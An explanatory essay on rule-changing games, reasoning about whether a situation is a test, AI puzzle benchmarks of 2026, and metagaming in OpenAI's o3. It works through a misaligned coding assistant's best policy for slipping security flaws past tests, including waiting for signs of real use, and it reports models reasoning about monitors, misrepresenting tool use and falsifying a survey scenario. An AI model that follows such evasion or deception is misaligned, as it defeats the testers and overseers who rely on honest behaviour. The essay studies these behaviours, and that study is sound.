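Howard's metagames add new ways to choose but never alter the payoffs of the basic game. In Nomic, which the philosopher Peter Suber invented in 1982, players can change almost anything about the game, and changing a rule is an ordinary part of a turn. His account of the game, *Nomic*, lists 29 initial rules, sixteen "immutable" and thirteen "mutable".

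The immutable rules can be changed, but less easily than the mutable ones. Players must first vote unanimously to make an immutable rule mutable, and can then amend it like any other mutable rule. If a mutable rule conflicts with an immutable one, the immutable rule prevails. Suber modelled these two layers on the relationship between ordinary laws and a constitution. The US Congress, for example, can't pass an ordinary law to reduce the majority it needs to override a president's veto.

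On each turn, a player proposes one change to the rules, everyone votes, and the player throws a die and adds the result to their score. The first to reach 100 points wins. Changes need a unanimous vote at first, but after two rounds a simple majority is enough. A game between Ann, Ben and Cara might begin like this:

1. Ann proposes that players throw two dice instead of one. All three vote for the change, which takes effect at once, so Ann throws two dice and scores 7.
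2. Ben would like the winner to be the player who has passed the most proposals, but an immutable rule makes points the normal way to win. He therefore proposes making that rule mutable. Cara votes against the proposal, so it fails and Ben loses 10 points before throwing the dice.
3. Cara proposes that anyone whose proposal has just passed should throw the dice twice. Everyone agrees, and Cara throws twice. Ann objects that Cara is applying the change retroactively, which an immutable rule forbids.

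The initial rules give the job of settling disputes to the player before the one whose turn it is, so Ben becomes the Judge. He decides that the vote ended before Cara threw the dice, so nothing was applied retroactively. Only a unanimous vote of the other players could overrule him, and Cara is unlikely to vote against her own extra points.

The first rule in the set requires players to obey the rules. A German philosopher wrote to Suber that this rule should be outside the game, in a shell that nobody could alter. Suber disagreed. He had written the rule down so that players could amend it, and he wrote that they would "deserve what they get" if they repealed it.

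Players can also win by making it impossible to settle whether a move is legal, because the first player who then can't complete a turn wins. A cunning player might therefore propose a rule that looks harmless but later leads to a contradiction.

Rules can also have more than two layers. In Agora, a long-running version of Nomic, every rule has a numerical power between 0.1 and 4.0.

In Nomic, as in a race, the enforced rules can differ from the written ones. Suber warned players who wanted a computer to keep score that a program may need more precision than a rule provides. A programmer who picks an interpretation on their own is making a decision that belongs to the Judge, perhaps without anyone noticing.

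Vanyel, a Nomic player, argued that errors in the game's official record call for two different approaches. If someone announces the wrong result of a vote, play should continue as if they had announced the right one. Vanyel called this approach Platonic. But if everyone has believed for months that a player left the game, and a technicality means the player never did, recalculating every vote and tax since then would be hopeless. It would be better to treat the player as having left, which Vanyel called the pragmatic approach. Vanyel wrote a new set of rules to allow for both.

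### Telling a move from a change of rules

A chess program can treat the rules as a fixed function that takes a position and a move and gives the next position, so it needs to track only the position. In Nomic, a player has to track a pair (*p*, *R*), where *p* is the position, including the scores and whose turn it is, and *R* is the set of rules in force. Throwing the dice changes *p* but not *R*. Ann's successful proposal changed *R*, which changed what every later throw would be worth.

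A player can detect a change in *R* by noticing that the same action in the same position now has a different result, but only if the player's idea of the position is complete. In chess, a king that has moved can no longer castle, even if it has returned to its original square. A player who had forgotten the earlier move would see a familiar board on which castling was no longer legal, and might wrongly conclude that the rules had changed.

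Watching for votes isn't enough either. Steve (1997), another Nomic player, pointed out that the game's definition of a rule change leaves open whether a rule's effect can count as one, or only an adopted proposal. The initial rules seem to include an example. Unless someone amends it, the rule requiring unanimous votes becomes a majority rule after the second round, without any proposal or vote.

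If we count the rulebook as part of the position, a single larger function could take (*p*, *R*) and a move and give the next pair. Nothing would change that function, so one could argue that the distinction between moves and rule changes is unnecessary. The mathematics is sound, and the function would suit a program that only had to predict a game with precise rules. In a real game of Nomic, it would also have to cover how Ben will rule as Judge and what people will do if they repeal the duty to obey, and nobody has a rulebook for those.

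The larger function would also hide the difference between ordinary actions and rule changes, which matters to anyone deciding what to do. Nomic's initial rules permit any action that no rule prohibits or regulates, except changing the rules, which is allowed only if some rule permits it. If no rule covers either action, a player may hum during someone else's turn but may not change the scoring. To apply this test, the player has to know which actions count as rule changes, who may make them and by what procedure.

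Suppose our chess program finds that its bishop can suddenly move along a row. The organisers may have switched to a variant of chess, changing both the written and the enforced rules. Or a fault may have disabled the check on bishop moves, so the software accepts the move even though it is still illegal. If the program itself had edited the checking code, that too would have changed what the software enforces but not the rules of the event. The board would look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, the program needs to know who has the authority to change the rules and whether they have used it.

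## Can evidence from inside a system show what lies outside it?

The chess program whose bishop can suddenly move along a row can't tell from the board why the move is possible. It can look for clues elsewhere, such as messages from the organisers, and work out how much each should change its beliefs. It can use the same method to judge whether its game is official or a rehearsal. A clue helps only if it is more likely in one case than in the other, and the people running a rehearsal can often remove such differences.

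### Weighing clues

Suppose the program starts out 5% sure that its game is official, which means odds of 1 to 19. It then finds emails on the disk in which a player complains about a ruling. Half of official events leave such emails behind, but only 5% of rehearsals do, so the emails are ten times likelier if the game is official. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio:

1/19 × 10 = 10/19

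Odds of 10 to 19 are a probability of 10/29, or about 34%. A rehearsal is still more likely, because rehearsals were much more common to begin with.

The program also finds a reply from the arbiter. Arbiters answer 90% of real complaints, and people who write fake complaints for a rehearsal add a fake answer 60% of the time. Once there is a complaint, a reply is therefore only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely in an official event as in a rehearsal. The program has already counted the complaint, so it should multiply its odds by 1.5, which gives 15 to 19, or a 44% chance that the game is official. If it treated the reply as a separate clue, it would multiply its odds by 15, because replies turn up in 45% of official events and 3% of rehearsals, and it would wrongly become 89% sure that the game was official.

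An agent can make the same mistake in the other direction, counting a dozen odd details as a dozen signs of a simulation when a single badly configured network explains them all. Contrary evidence may not correct the error. At least one Claude model continued to believe it was in a simulation after finding evidence against it.

Some observations should not change the program's estimate. If a script copies a person's moves and pauses exactly, what the program sees is equally likely whether the script or the person is playing. The ratio is therefore 1, and the program stays 5% sure however many such moves it sees.

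The absence of a clue can also be evidence. Suppose 80% of official games contain some sign that never appears in a rehearsal. Seeing no sign is five times as likely in a rehearsal as in an official game, so a program that was 50% confident its game was official should lower that confidence to about 17% if it sees no sign.

### Counting the rehearsals

When the program has no more clues about whether a game is official, its answer depends on the starting probability. If one game in twenty is official, 5% seems the obvious choice, though how to count games is less clear when the program can't remember earlier ones.

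Suppose the organisers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they run one rehearsal. If it lands tails, they run a rehearsal, wipe the program's memory, and then run an official game that looks exactly the same. The program knows all this and finds itself in a game. This is a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, on which the philosophers Adam Elga and David Lewis disagreed. Elga's approach gives each of the three possible games a probability of 1/3, so the chance that this one is official is 1/3. Lewis's approach keeps the chance of heads at 1/2 and splits the other half equally between the two games that follow tails, so the chance that this one is official is 1/4.

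The program could therefore know everything about the arrangement and still not know which number to start from. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) connects this puzzle to AI testing, because developers can run many copies of a system with identical memories.

### When the tester chooses the evidence

To give the emails a weight of ten, the program needs the frequency of such emails in rehearsals. Past frequencies are a less reliable guide here than they are for coin tosses, because testers can change the rehearsals in response to what the program has learned. If the organisers find out that the program looks for complaints, they can put complaints in every rehearsal. The emails would then be twice as likely in a rehearsal as in an official game, and finding them should lower the program's probability that the game is official from 5% to 2.6%. A program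 that kept using the old ratio would raise it to 34%.

Whether a request is a test depends on why it was sent. A researcher might send it to see what a model will do, while a customer might send the same request because they want the answer. The wording can be evidence about who sent it, but researchers can change how their tests look at any time. A model may therefore recognise fewer tests after researchers make them more realistic, even if the model itself has not changed.

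Some testers don't try to disguise their tests. A school exam has to make the task clear, as do many of the exercises developers use to train AI models. Such tests may keep a recognisable form for years, so an agent could be very good at spotting them and still miss a covert test.

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) compare covert tests to honeypots, the decoy computers that antivirus companies set up. Viruses are designed to avoid revealing themselves on decoys, and the companies respond by building better ones. Kovařík and colleagues leave open which side would win a similar race between AI models and their testers, because more capable AI will help both to build realistic tests and to detect them.

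The tester has to fake everything the agent can check, which is easy for a few emails and much harder for a player's ten-year public record. But a tester who also controls the real task can instead restrict it to situations that the tests can reproduce.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can test a new model on real conversations instead of inventing realistic ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations between users and an older model, removes identifying details and the older model's last reply, and has the new model write that reply instead. Other AI models then check the replies for misbehaviour. Apart from the missing details, everything the new model reads in the conversation comes from real use.

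GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed conversations and nearly all the material in traditional test sets as evaluations. The label was therefore good evidence of a traditional test rather than real use, with a likelihood ratio of about 18 to 1, but it gave almost no evidence for telling a replay from real use.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared forecasts from replays with what models did after release. For kinds of misbehaviour that had become at least 1.5 times more or less common, replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

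Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the live system, and much less to differences between the old conversations and the new ones. It is easier for a replay to reproduce the text a model reads than the results of its actions.

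This is a bigger problem for agents that write code, because one session can depend on hundreds of responses from other software. OpenAI used another AI model to imitate those responses. At first, a judge mistook the imitation sessions for real ones in only 11.6% of comparisons. After OpenAI gave the imitating model a copy of the code and a record of past responses, among other help, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

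OpenAI replays only one reply at a time, so the method doesn't show how the user would have answered the new model. It is also unlikely to catch behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It makes ordinary behaviour easier to measure, but developers still need artificial tests for rare disasters, which a model is more likely to recognise as tests.

### Could a brain in a vat think that it is one?

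Philosophers have long discussed a case in which the imitation is perfect. Suppose your brain has always been in a vat, and a computer sends it exactly the signals that a body in an ordinary world would send. Everything would seem as it does now, so no observation could change the odds that you are in a vat. Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that we can reject this possibility without evidence, because a brain that had always been in a vat could not truly think that it was in one.

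His argument relies on the idea that a person's surroundings partly determine what their words and thoughts are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* illustrates this with an earlier thought experiment of Putnam's. Oscar lives on Earth and Toscar on Twin Earth, which is identical except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical structure. Neither knows any chemistry, and nothing in their heads distinguishes them. But when each points at a glass and says "That is water", Oscar is talking about H₂O and Toscar about the other liquid, because those are the liquids they and their neighbours have always dealt with.

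Putnam's argument about the brain then runs roughly as follows:

1. A brain that has always been in a vat has never had any dealings with real vats, so its word "vat" refers at most to the vats in its simulated world.
2. In that world it has a body and walks around, and it isn't in one of those vats. Its thought "I am a brain in a vat" is therefore false.
3. If I am not such a brain, my thought "I am a brain in a vat" is also false.
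4. The thought is therefore false whichever I am.

The main reply is that the argument shows only that a certain sentence is false. To conclude that I am not in a vat, I also have to know what the sentence means when I use it, and on Putnam's theory that depends on whether I am in a vat. A brain in a vat could follow the same four steps, correctly conclude that its sentence was false, and still be in the vat. *Perspectival externalism is the antidote for radical skepticism* identifies a 1986 paper by Anthony Brueckner as an important criticism of Putnam.

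Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, describes a common form of the reply, which is that if Putnam were right, we could not know what our own words mean. Ludwig denies that this follows. Most philosophers who accept Putnam's view of meaning likewise hold that people can know their own thoughts without first investigating their surroundings. Even so, it is hard to see how the four steps could reassure anyone seriously worried, since the brain in the vat would find them just as convincing.

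The argument also covers very few cases. It doesn't apply if somebody put your brain in a vat last night, because you learned the word "vat" from people who had seen vats, and your word would still refer to real ones. Similarly, a language model learned the word "test" from text written by people who give tests, so it can correctly think that it is in one.

### What a misaligned AI would do

An agent that can't tell a test from the real thing still has to choose what to do. Kovařík and colleagues worked out the best policy for a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with its developer's. In their example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and releases it only if none of its code has a security flaw. Users then give it 10,000 real tasks. An aligned assistant writes only secure code, and the company initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned.

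If a misaligned assistant inserted flaws at random in 1% of tasks, it would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 20,000, so the company could be very confident in an assistant that passed. But a misaligned assistant that could recognise the tests would behave perfectly until its release, so passing would prove nothing about its aims.

Now suppose the assistant can't distinguish tests from real tasks and remembers nothing between them. It has to pick one probability *p* of inserting a flaw and use it every time. If it cares only about how many flaws reach users, it maximises

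(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*

The first part is its chance of passing, and the second is the average number of flaws after release. The best choice is *p* = 1/1,001. The table compares this with the result when the assistant can always tell whether a task is real, and when 1% of real tasks contain an unmistakable sign that they are real.

| What the assistant can tell | Its best policy | Chance of release | Average flaws if released |
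|---|---|---|---|
| Always knows which tasks are real | Insert a flaw in every real task | 100% | 10,000 |
| Never knows | Insert a flaw in 1 task in 1,001 | 37% | 10 |
| Sees a sure sign in 1% of real tasks | Insert a flaw only when it sees the sign | 100% | 100 |

In the last case, extra tests are useless because the assistant behaves well in all of them. By the same arithmetic, if a sure sign appeared in slightly more than one real task in 1,001, waiting for it would be the best policy. If instead tests often contain a giveaway and real tasks rarely do, a task without one is probably real. The assistant may then insert a flaw whenever it sees no giveaway, but a test that lacks one can catch it.

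If the assistant never knows whether it is being tested, running 10,000 tests would still leave it a 37% chance of release, but it would insert only about one flaw on average afterwards. The tests improve its behaviour without making it easier to catch. This result depends on the assistant not minding secure work. Chen and colleagues instead assumed that a misaligned AI would rather not be released than do as its developer wants. If it values a bad action at 4 and a good one at −1, release is worthwhile for it only if it behaves well at most 80% of the time. It would then have at most a 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, chance of passing 20 tests.

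These calculations assume that the company notices every flaw. Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking such simple models too literally and point out that a misaligned AI would prefer kinds of harm its testers can't detect.

### Acting without knowing

Uncertainty about whether a task is real makes no difference to the aligned AI in Chen and colleagues' model, because the same action is best in both cases. Other agents may have a reason to act differently. Suppose our chess program discovers that it can edit the file that records the position. In a rehearsal, doing so would usefully expose a fault, but in an official game it would ruin the result. If *p* is the probability that the game is official, the program can expect to do more good than harm by editing the file only if

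(1 − *p*) × gain > *p* × harm

If *p* is 5%, the harm has to be less than 19 times the gain. Finding the emails raises *p* to 34% and lowers the limit to 1.9 times. If ruining an official game is 100 times as bad as exposing the fault is good, the program would have to be more than 99% sure it was in a rehearsal.

A developer deciding whether to release an AI can use the same calculation. If the harm from a bad action would be 19 times the benefit of a good one, release is worthwhile only if the AI is more than 95% likely to act well.

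The rule is only as reliable as the probability that goes into it. If the harm is ten times the gain, a program that sees a 5% chance that its game is official should go ahead. But if it misjudged the clues and the right figure was 34%, going ahead would be a serious mistake. Even when the calculation favours editing the file, it doesn't give the program permission to do so.

The program may also be able to ask whether the game is official. Suppose the harm is ten times the gain and asking loses the equivalent of a tenth of the gain. Editing the file without asking is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 of the gain on average. If the organisers answer truthfully, asking first and editing only in a rehearsal is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. Asking whether it may edit the file is more useful, because the program can act on the answer even if the organisers would rather not reveal whether the game is official.

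Sometimes the agent doesn't need to know whether its situation is real. People who hear a fire alarm leave the building whether or not it is a drill. If an action is at least as good as every alternative whether or not the situation is real, the agent can choose it whatever the value of *p*. The chess program could leave the file alone, keep playing and report the fault. This protects an official game, and in a rehearsal it may be nearly as useful as editing the file. If reporting the fault achieves 90% of the gain from editing the file in a rehearsal, knowing for certain that the game was a rehearsal would add only the other 10%.

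Treating everything as real doesn't always work. In a security exercise, the organisers may want an agent to break into certain machines, and it would fail the task if it left them alone in case they belonged to somebody else. The organisers can solve this by listing the machines the agent may attack. As long as the list is correct, the agent only has to stay within it and doesn't need to work out whether the exercise is a simulation.

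## How well do AI models discover rules they were not told?

An agent with a correct list of the machines it may attack doesn't have to discover that rule, but people rarely write down every rule that matters. The best AI models of late 2026 are very good at working out the rules of small, unfamiliar games. In March 2026, leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, but in November one scored 100%. There is much less evidence about whether models notice that a rule has changed, see that they could change one themselves, or recognise when they have too little evidence to be sure of one.

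The card game Eleusis shows how a player can have one of these abilities without another. The dealer thinks of a secret rule about which card may follow which, and the other players learn only whether the dealer accepts each card they play. Suppose the dealer has accepted a red 3, a black 8, a red 5 and a black 10. The rule might be that colours alternate, or that odd and even numbers do. Both rules allow a red 7 next, so playing one wouldn't help a player choose between them. Playing a red 4 would, because only the colour rule allows it.

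A player who announced the colour rule without trying a card like the red 4 could be right only by luck. If the dealer secretly switched rules halfway through, the player would also have to notice that the earlier results no longer counted. Players can't change the rule in Eleusis, but in Nomic they propose a change on every turn.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games described in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has some or all of seven controls: five keys, an undo action and a way to select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the shapes are, what the controls do or how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals.

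Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers checked that a program pressing controls at random for a million steps could not beat any level after the first.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula for a game with *L* levels, of which the player completes the first *k*. The score is the smaller of these two numbers:

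(1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *L*)

Σ(*l* = 1 to *k*) *l* × min(1.15, (*hₗ*/*aₗ*)²) / (1 + 2 + … + *L*)

Here *hₗ* is the number of actions in the human baseline for level *l*, set by first-time players, and *aₗ* is the number taken by the player being scored. In a six-level game, a player who completes only the first three levels and matches the human baseline on each scores 6/21, or 29%. A player who takes twice as many actions on those levels scores 7%. Completing only the tutorial at the human baseline scores 4.8%, so a model that scored below 1% was having trouble from the start.

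An early preview of ARC-AGI-3 penalised agents less for trying everything than the current version does. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the organisers ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties, and an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a game. Under the current formula, an agent that needs ten times as many actions as the human baseline gets 1% of the credit for the level.

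People solved every game during testing, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%. To score 100%, a player has to complete every level and match the baseline's efficiency on the weighted average, so especially quick levels can make up for some slower ones.

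### From below 1% to 100%

The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch was 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of scores, lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in early July, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 later that month, and 99.95% for GPT-6 at the beginning of September.

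Scores since then depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and controls how much of its history the model receives. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. A "provider adapter" instead preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The table combines ARC Prize's scores with figures for the standard harness, most of which come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

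| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 99.09% in November. Cheaper models still score far lower. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%.

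ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track what was happening. In one game, it noted the level, the direction of a hub and the lengths of various mechanisms, and worked out which control performed each operation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models, found this impressive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he wrote that the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

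A high score could also come partly from familiarity. ARC Prize noticed this with its earlier puzzles, which also use coloured grids but don't let the player experiment. Google's Gemini 3 received one of these puzzles as numbers alone, with no indication of its source, and still used their standard colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta. It had evidently seen many such puzzles in training.

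For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation released 25 games, held back 110, and tested Astra on 55 of the held-back games. Astra couldn't have memorised their solutions from the public set. Practice on similar games may still have helped it, just as a person who has played many video games knows to try each button first. If it did, the result would be weaker evidence of how Astra handles wholly unfamiliar systems, but Astra would still have had to find each game's rules.

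### What was holding the models back?

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve long-standing problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on puzzle games. The company found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters.

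OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised text instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Neither change gave the model any information about the games, so a good part of its apparent inability to learn rules came from forgetting what it had learned.

Memory also accounts for much of the gap between Astra's two scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the provider adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. But the headline overstates the harness's role, because the model also improved. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%.

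François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, conceded that using different settings for different companies' models creates "a potential parity issue". The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considered this acceptable if the settings and cost were clear. The standard harness is useful for comparing models under the same handicap, but the adapter seems a better guide to what a model can discover, since a person playing the same game would not forget their reasoning after each move.

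Other researchers changed how the model investigates a game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness that makes a model work somewhat like a physicist:

1. The model decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties to track.
2. It writes a program that predicts how each action will change them.
3. It checks the program against everything that has happened so far.
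4. It uses the program to plan its moves, and revises both the program and the plan when a prediction fails.

With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 98.98%. Zeng and colleagues reran any game with a score below 80 using a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. This raised both figures, but the reruns probably don't explain most of Sol's rise from 13.3%. Sol could evidently state a rule precisely and test it when the harness gave it a procedure.

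A smaller model can also do well with this kind of discipline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tests its ideas with short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, so we can't tell how much the files contributed.

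### Harder rules in plain text

Memory and method don't explain every failure. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) introduces 70 games in which the player sees a short string of text, often a single line, and responds with single characters. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. The games need no visual skill, and nearly all are short enough for a model to see the whole history at once.

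In one game, the player has already learned that using an object shown as "n" builds a bridge. A later level has a barrier three characters wide ("vvv"), which is too wide for the bridge. The player can switch to a "creative mode", a practice area where steps don't count towards the level's limit. Experimenting there, they find that standing on "~" makes the bridge three times as long. By now they can no longer win the level, so they let the remaining steps run out and start again. This time they carry the "~" to the barrier, stand on it, build the longer bridge and reach the goal.

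Other rules are stranger. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, based on logic puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie, the knaves start telling the truth when the knights outnumber them.

Each of the 70 games was beaten by at least one person on their first try. This is a looser standard than an average human score, because many players were keen puzzle-solvers, some played for more than an hour without a break, and nobody had to beat every game. The best model, Claude Opus 5, beat 50 games and the weakest, Qwen 3.6 27B, beat one. Between them, the models beat 57 games, but only 9 of the 20 hardest. Most models had a single attempt at each game. The runs ended in August 2026, before GPT-6 came out, so the best current models may do considerably better.

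Battleday and colleagues then gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules and goal, with no advice on strategy. It beat 69 games, compared with 18 when it had to find the rules itself. The model could nearly always use a rule once it knew it, so its main difficulty was finding the rule. On levels that both it and people beat, which exclude those where it never found the rule, the model averaged 46 steps and people averaged 49.

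More elaborate harnesses had helped a lot on ARC-AGI-3, but they made no difference where Battleday and colleagues could compare them. Opus 5 had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in a harness called Prime Agent, but on the hardest text games it did no better with Prime Agent than without it. A likely reason is that the basic harness already kept the model's reasoning and nearly all of its history. The model still had to come up with the right idea and an experiment to test it. For example, even with a complete record of every lily that failed to grow, a player would still have to think of looking at where the roses died.

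Perception seems to affect how well models do on ARC-AGI-3. Battleday and colleagues translated five of its games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people needed. Leading models had scored below 1% on the visual games that March. Five games are a small sample, and choosing which features of the picture to describe may give away part of the answer. Still, the result suggests that some models that seemed unable to infer a rule had trouble working out what was on the screen.

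### Rules the player can move

The puzzle game Baba Is You displays its rules as blocks of words in the level. While the blocks WALL, IS and STOP are in a row, walls block the player. Pushing one of these blocks out of line lets the player walk through the walls, and lining up ROCK IS WIN lets the player win by touching a rock. A rule also sets what the player controls. Under BABA IS YOU, the player controls a small white creature, and changing the rule to WALL IS YOU would make them control the walls instead.

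In 2024, Cloos and colleagues built *Baba Is AI*, a simplified version of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, to test whether models could change rules as well as follow them. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash all failed badly when they had to change and combine rules in ways that went beyond the examples they had seen.

OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol beat the first stages of the original game, which already require the player to rearrange rules. So a current model can carry out at least simple plans that involve changing a rule. It is less clear whether it would discover by itself that a rule could be changed. Baba Is You came out in 2019, and people have written a great deal about it, so a model may know that the words can move before it starts playing.

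Baba Is You also doesn't test whether a model can get a rule change approved, because players may push any block they are able to push. In Nomic, a player needs the other players' votes to change a rule, so a model that was good at spotting useful changes might still be bad at getting them adopted, or might treat a proposal as if it had already passed.

### Changed rules and thin evidence

Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor DiG-bench measures directly whether a model notices that a rule has changed. According to *VISTA* (2026), the levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game share the same basic mechanics but introduce new objects and constraints. A player has to build on earlier discoveries but seldom has to discard them.

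Some of the text games come closer. In one, stepping over an underscore reverses the order in which the player has to reach the goals. If the player misses this, a plan that used to work will fail. But the reversal follows from a fixed rule of the game, and the player's own move triggers it. In a stricter test, the organisers would change the game without warning and count how many failed predictions the model made before it stopped relying on the old rule.

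The rules of creative mode may be similar but not identical to those of the main game, so a player who learns something in creative mode has to check that it also works in the main game.

It is also hard to tell from a winning score whether a model knows when it has too little evidence. A model can win by acting on a rule that happens to hold in every level it meets, like an Eleusis player who plays only cards that fit both theories. In the text games, Gemini almost stopped using creative mode when it had the rules, so its experiments seem to have been a response to not knowing them. But going from no rules to a complete description is a large change, and a model that responds to it might still be overconfident after three or four encouraging moves.

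The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 penalises caution heavily. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions and the model could also finish in 20. If it spends ten extra actions checking that it has understood the rule, its credit falls to (20/30)², or 44%. The extra certainty may help in later levels, which count for more, but the model can't weigh that benefit against the lost credit. As OpenAI points out, nobody tells the models how ARC Prize will score them, and they can't see their score as they play.

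## How do AI models reason about who is judging them?

When nobody tells a model how it is scored, it may try to guess. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 write out their reasoning before they answer or act, in text called a chain of thought, so researchers can read some of these guesses. In one test, an unfinished version of o3 had instructions not to use code for intermediate calculations. It considered whether anyone would know if it did, worked out that people monitoring the conversation would see the code run, and concluded that it had better obey.

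Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published this example on OpenAI's alignment research blog in March 2026, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They found that metagaming, or reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario, became more common during o3's training. Later experiments show that a model's beliefs about its judge can change what it does, at least on programming tasks. But models that notice a judge are often wrong about its identity or its criteria.

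### Metagaming and evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Metagaming is broader. A model is metagaming when it follows its instructions only because a monitor might notice if it didn't, whether it is in a test, in training or working for a customer. It may not have considered which of these it is in, or it may be unsure. In one chain of thought, o3 speculated about what "the evaluation" might compute and, a moment later, about what "the training environment" might look for.

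A model can also metagame and be wrong about the judge. Suppose a test checks whether a model will refuse dangerous instructions. The model may realise it is being tested, conclude that the test rewards obedience, and carry the instructions out.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya had another AI model read the chains of thought and flag the relevant passages. In the five tests they studied most closely, nearly every sample that showed evaluation awareness also showed metagaming, and the few exceptions looked like labelling errors. They also adjusted o3's internal activity so that it would treat its situation more like a test or more like real use. The same adjustment made o3 behave better on some tests and worse on others, and sometimes adjusting in either direction removed the misbehaviour. They took this to mean that "test or real use" was not the distinction that mattered for o3's behaviour.

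### What changed during o3's training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared checkpoints of o3, copies saved at different points during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. On tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the rate at which o3 remarked that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. That rate stayed at zero on difficult engineering tests, but metagaming in general rose on both kinds of test.

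This stretch of training included no alignment tests, so o3 had not learned to recognise them through practice. It also did not get significantly better at telling real transcripts from tests when researchers asked it to. Training seems to have made o3 more inclined to reason about judges but no better at spotting them.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, recalled that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, first saw unprompted remarks about tests in early 2025, from Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. Apollo later worked with OpenAI on a short course of alignment training. Evaluation awareness became more common even though they had removed the examples that showed it from the training data.

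The five tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked at most closely put o3 in invented situations:

- In Powerseeking Survey Falsification, the model privately answers a survey about upgrades it might receive. It then has to give a copy to a safety board, which will deny the upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking.
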